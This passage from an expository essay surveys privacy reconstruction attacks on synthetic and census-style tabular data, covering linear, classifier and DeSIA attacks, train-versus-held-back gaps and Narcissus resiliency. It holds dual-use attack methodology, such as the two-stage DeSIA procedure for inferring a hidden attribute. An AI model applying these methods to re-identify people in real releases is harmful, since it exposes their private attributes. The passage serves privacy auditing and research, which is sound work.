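If 90% of people like the target smoke and the game sets the target's smoking status by coin flip, a "non-smoker" result creates an unusual record. Generators often leak more about unusual records, so the game could overstate the risk to typical people.

This objection is weak against the linear attack, which treats each secret as one unknown in the same set of counts, whether or not its value is typical. It is stronger against the nearest-row and classifier attacks. An auditor can't settle the matter by scoring typical and untypical flips separately, because an attacker who only follows the pattern would get nearly all the typical flips right and nearly all the untypical ones wrong.

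The auditor can keep the real secret values and use a control group instead. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) did this in *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data* when they compared fourteen attacks on thirteen methods for producing a safe table, including older ones that edit real records. For one test they trained on 1,000 census records and hid only income, a yes-or-no field. Their score gives more weight to rare answers, so always guessing the more common one scores 50.

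| Method | Score on training records | Score on held-back records | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression (removes rare combinations) | 92.8 | 72.8 | 20.0 |
| TabDDPM (diffusion model) | 86.4 | 72.9 | 13.5 |
| Rank swapping (exchanges similar values) | 81.4 | 68.3 | 13.1 |
| Synthpop | 73.7 | 72.1 | 1.6 |
| MST (differentially private, ε = 1,000) | 59.9 | 58.9 | 1.0 |
| CTGAN | 51.2 | 50.7 | 0.5 |

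Synthpop and TabDDPM exposed records outside the training data equally, but TabDDPM exposed its training records far more. TabDDPM's gap of 13.5 between the training and held-back scores looks small beside RAP's 87.4%, partly because the scales differ. The gap excludes training records whose secret an attacker could have inferred from the general pattern anyway. TabDDPM's training score was halfway between its held-back score and perfect guessing. Similarly, a generator that copied half its records would score 75% in the coin-flip game, halfway between chance and a perfect score.

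Golob and colleagues also retested the linear attack with real secrets, and a random forest or small neural network usually beat it. On income with 1,000 records, the linear attack scored 63.3 and the neural network 70.1. This is partly because learning general patterns raises an attack's score on real secrets, and classifiers do that well. The test also used small synthetic tables, where Annamalai and colleagues had found the older attacks stronger, and did not include RAP. Across the fields tested, the linear attack's gap between training and held-back records was 1.2 to 7.3 points. An auditor should therefore run it alongside a classifier.

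### Does the attacker know too much?

The linear attack also requires the attacker to have the known fields of everyone in the table. An employer could have them for a synthetic version of a staff survey, since it holds every employee's age, sex and department. The assumption is harder to defend for a hospital table, because someone with 15 fields on every patient can probably see the diagnoses too.

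Annamalai and colleagues reply that differential privacy guards against a much stronger attacker, who knows every other record in full. They also note that agencies sometimes publish several versions of the same data. The US Census Bureau releases one of its income surveys both as individual records and as a synthetic file that includes tax data. An attacker could take the known fields from the first and use them to attack the second. Annamalai and colleagues did not test an attacker with an incomplete list, so it is unclear how quickly the attack's accuracy would fall.

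*DeSIA*, the 2025 attack on census-style tables, needs less. The attacker has only the target's known fields and separate records from a similar population. The data owner releases no synthetic rows, only counts, and fewer of them than there are people. The attack has two stages:

1. A solver looks for any table that fits the published counts, then rules out the secret value it found for the target and searches again. If no other table fits, the attacker knows the secret for certain.
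2. Otherwise, the attacker builds 20,000 practice tables from the separate records, adds the target to each with a random secret, and computes the same counts. A classifier then learns how the counts change with the target's secret.

The researchers tested this on blocks of census data with Hispanic origin as the secret, publishing one count for every four people. The attack reached an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.64 for the best earlier reconstruction attack. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it found 14% of the targets with the secret value, while the earlier attacks found almost none. When the researchers excluded the people whose secret the solver could prove, the AUC fell to 0.67. Adding noise to the counts weakened the attack but did not stop it.

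*DeSIA* gives everyone a random secret, not only the target, so the target no longer stands out. This suits published counts, which an agency computes the same way whatever the values are. It would suit a generator less well, because random secrets contain no pattern for the generator to learn, and an auditor could not measure utility on that field.

### What a raw score does with ε

The control group also changes how to read a main finding from Golob and colleagues. For six differentially private generators, raising ε from 0.1 to 10 increased the attackers' average score by 5.7 to 11.4 points, while raising it from 10 to 1,000 changed the score by −0.9 to +3.4 points. They conclude that the privacy budget stops affecting this attack at about ε = 10, because by then the generators have captured all the structure they can represent.

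But these are raw scores on training records. In the test on income, the gap between training and held-back records stayed between −0.1 and 2.1 points for all six generators, at both ε = 1 and ε = 1,000, and was never clearly above zero. Most of the rise up to ε = 10 therefore probably came from better general patterns, which is the same confound between utility and risk. The levelling-off shows where these generators stop becoming more informative about the population, but leakage about individuals may still be growing. Golob and colleagues cite membership attacks on two of the six that keep getting stronger up to ε = 1,000.

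The gap is an average too, so Golob and colleagues also checked who was most exposed by comparing the 10% of people whose known fields were most unusual to everyone else. With TabDDPM, the attack's score was 3.4 times as high on the unusual people as on the rest. With cell suppression, the smallest minorities were better protected than the White majority because the method removes many of those minorities' records. Black and Asian people, however, were more exposed than White people. Differential privacy spread the risk fairly evenly.

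They also turned the attribute attack into a membership test, reasoning that a record the attacker can fill in accurately is more likely to be a training record. For TabDDPM, they ranked 10,000 members by exposure, once with this test and once with a test based on distance to the nearest synthetic row. The two rankings put 3,269 members in different halves, compared with about 5,000 if the rankings were unrelated. The distance test tended to pick out people whose records the generator had nearly copied, while the attribute attack picked out unusual people with no near copy in the synthetic table.

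### When a reconstruction counts

Both the coin flip and the control group compare an attack with what it could achieve if the release did not contain the target's secret. In *Data Reconstruction*, Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) look for a general definition of that comparison and conclude that there may not be one that covers every case. They propose Narcissus resiliency, which compares an attack on a release based on the real data with the same attack on a release based on fresh data from the same population. If the second attack's reconstruction matches the real data about as often as the first's, the attacker has only described the population.

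Under this definition, an attacker achieves nothing by reporting that a table contains a 37-year-old non-smoker with asthma, since nearly any table from that population would contain one. Recovering a random code from a patient's file is a major success, because a release made from other people's data would almost never lead to the same code. Differential privacy is a special case of this definition.
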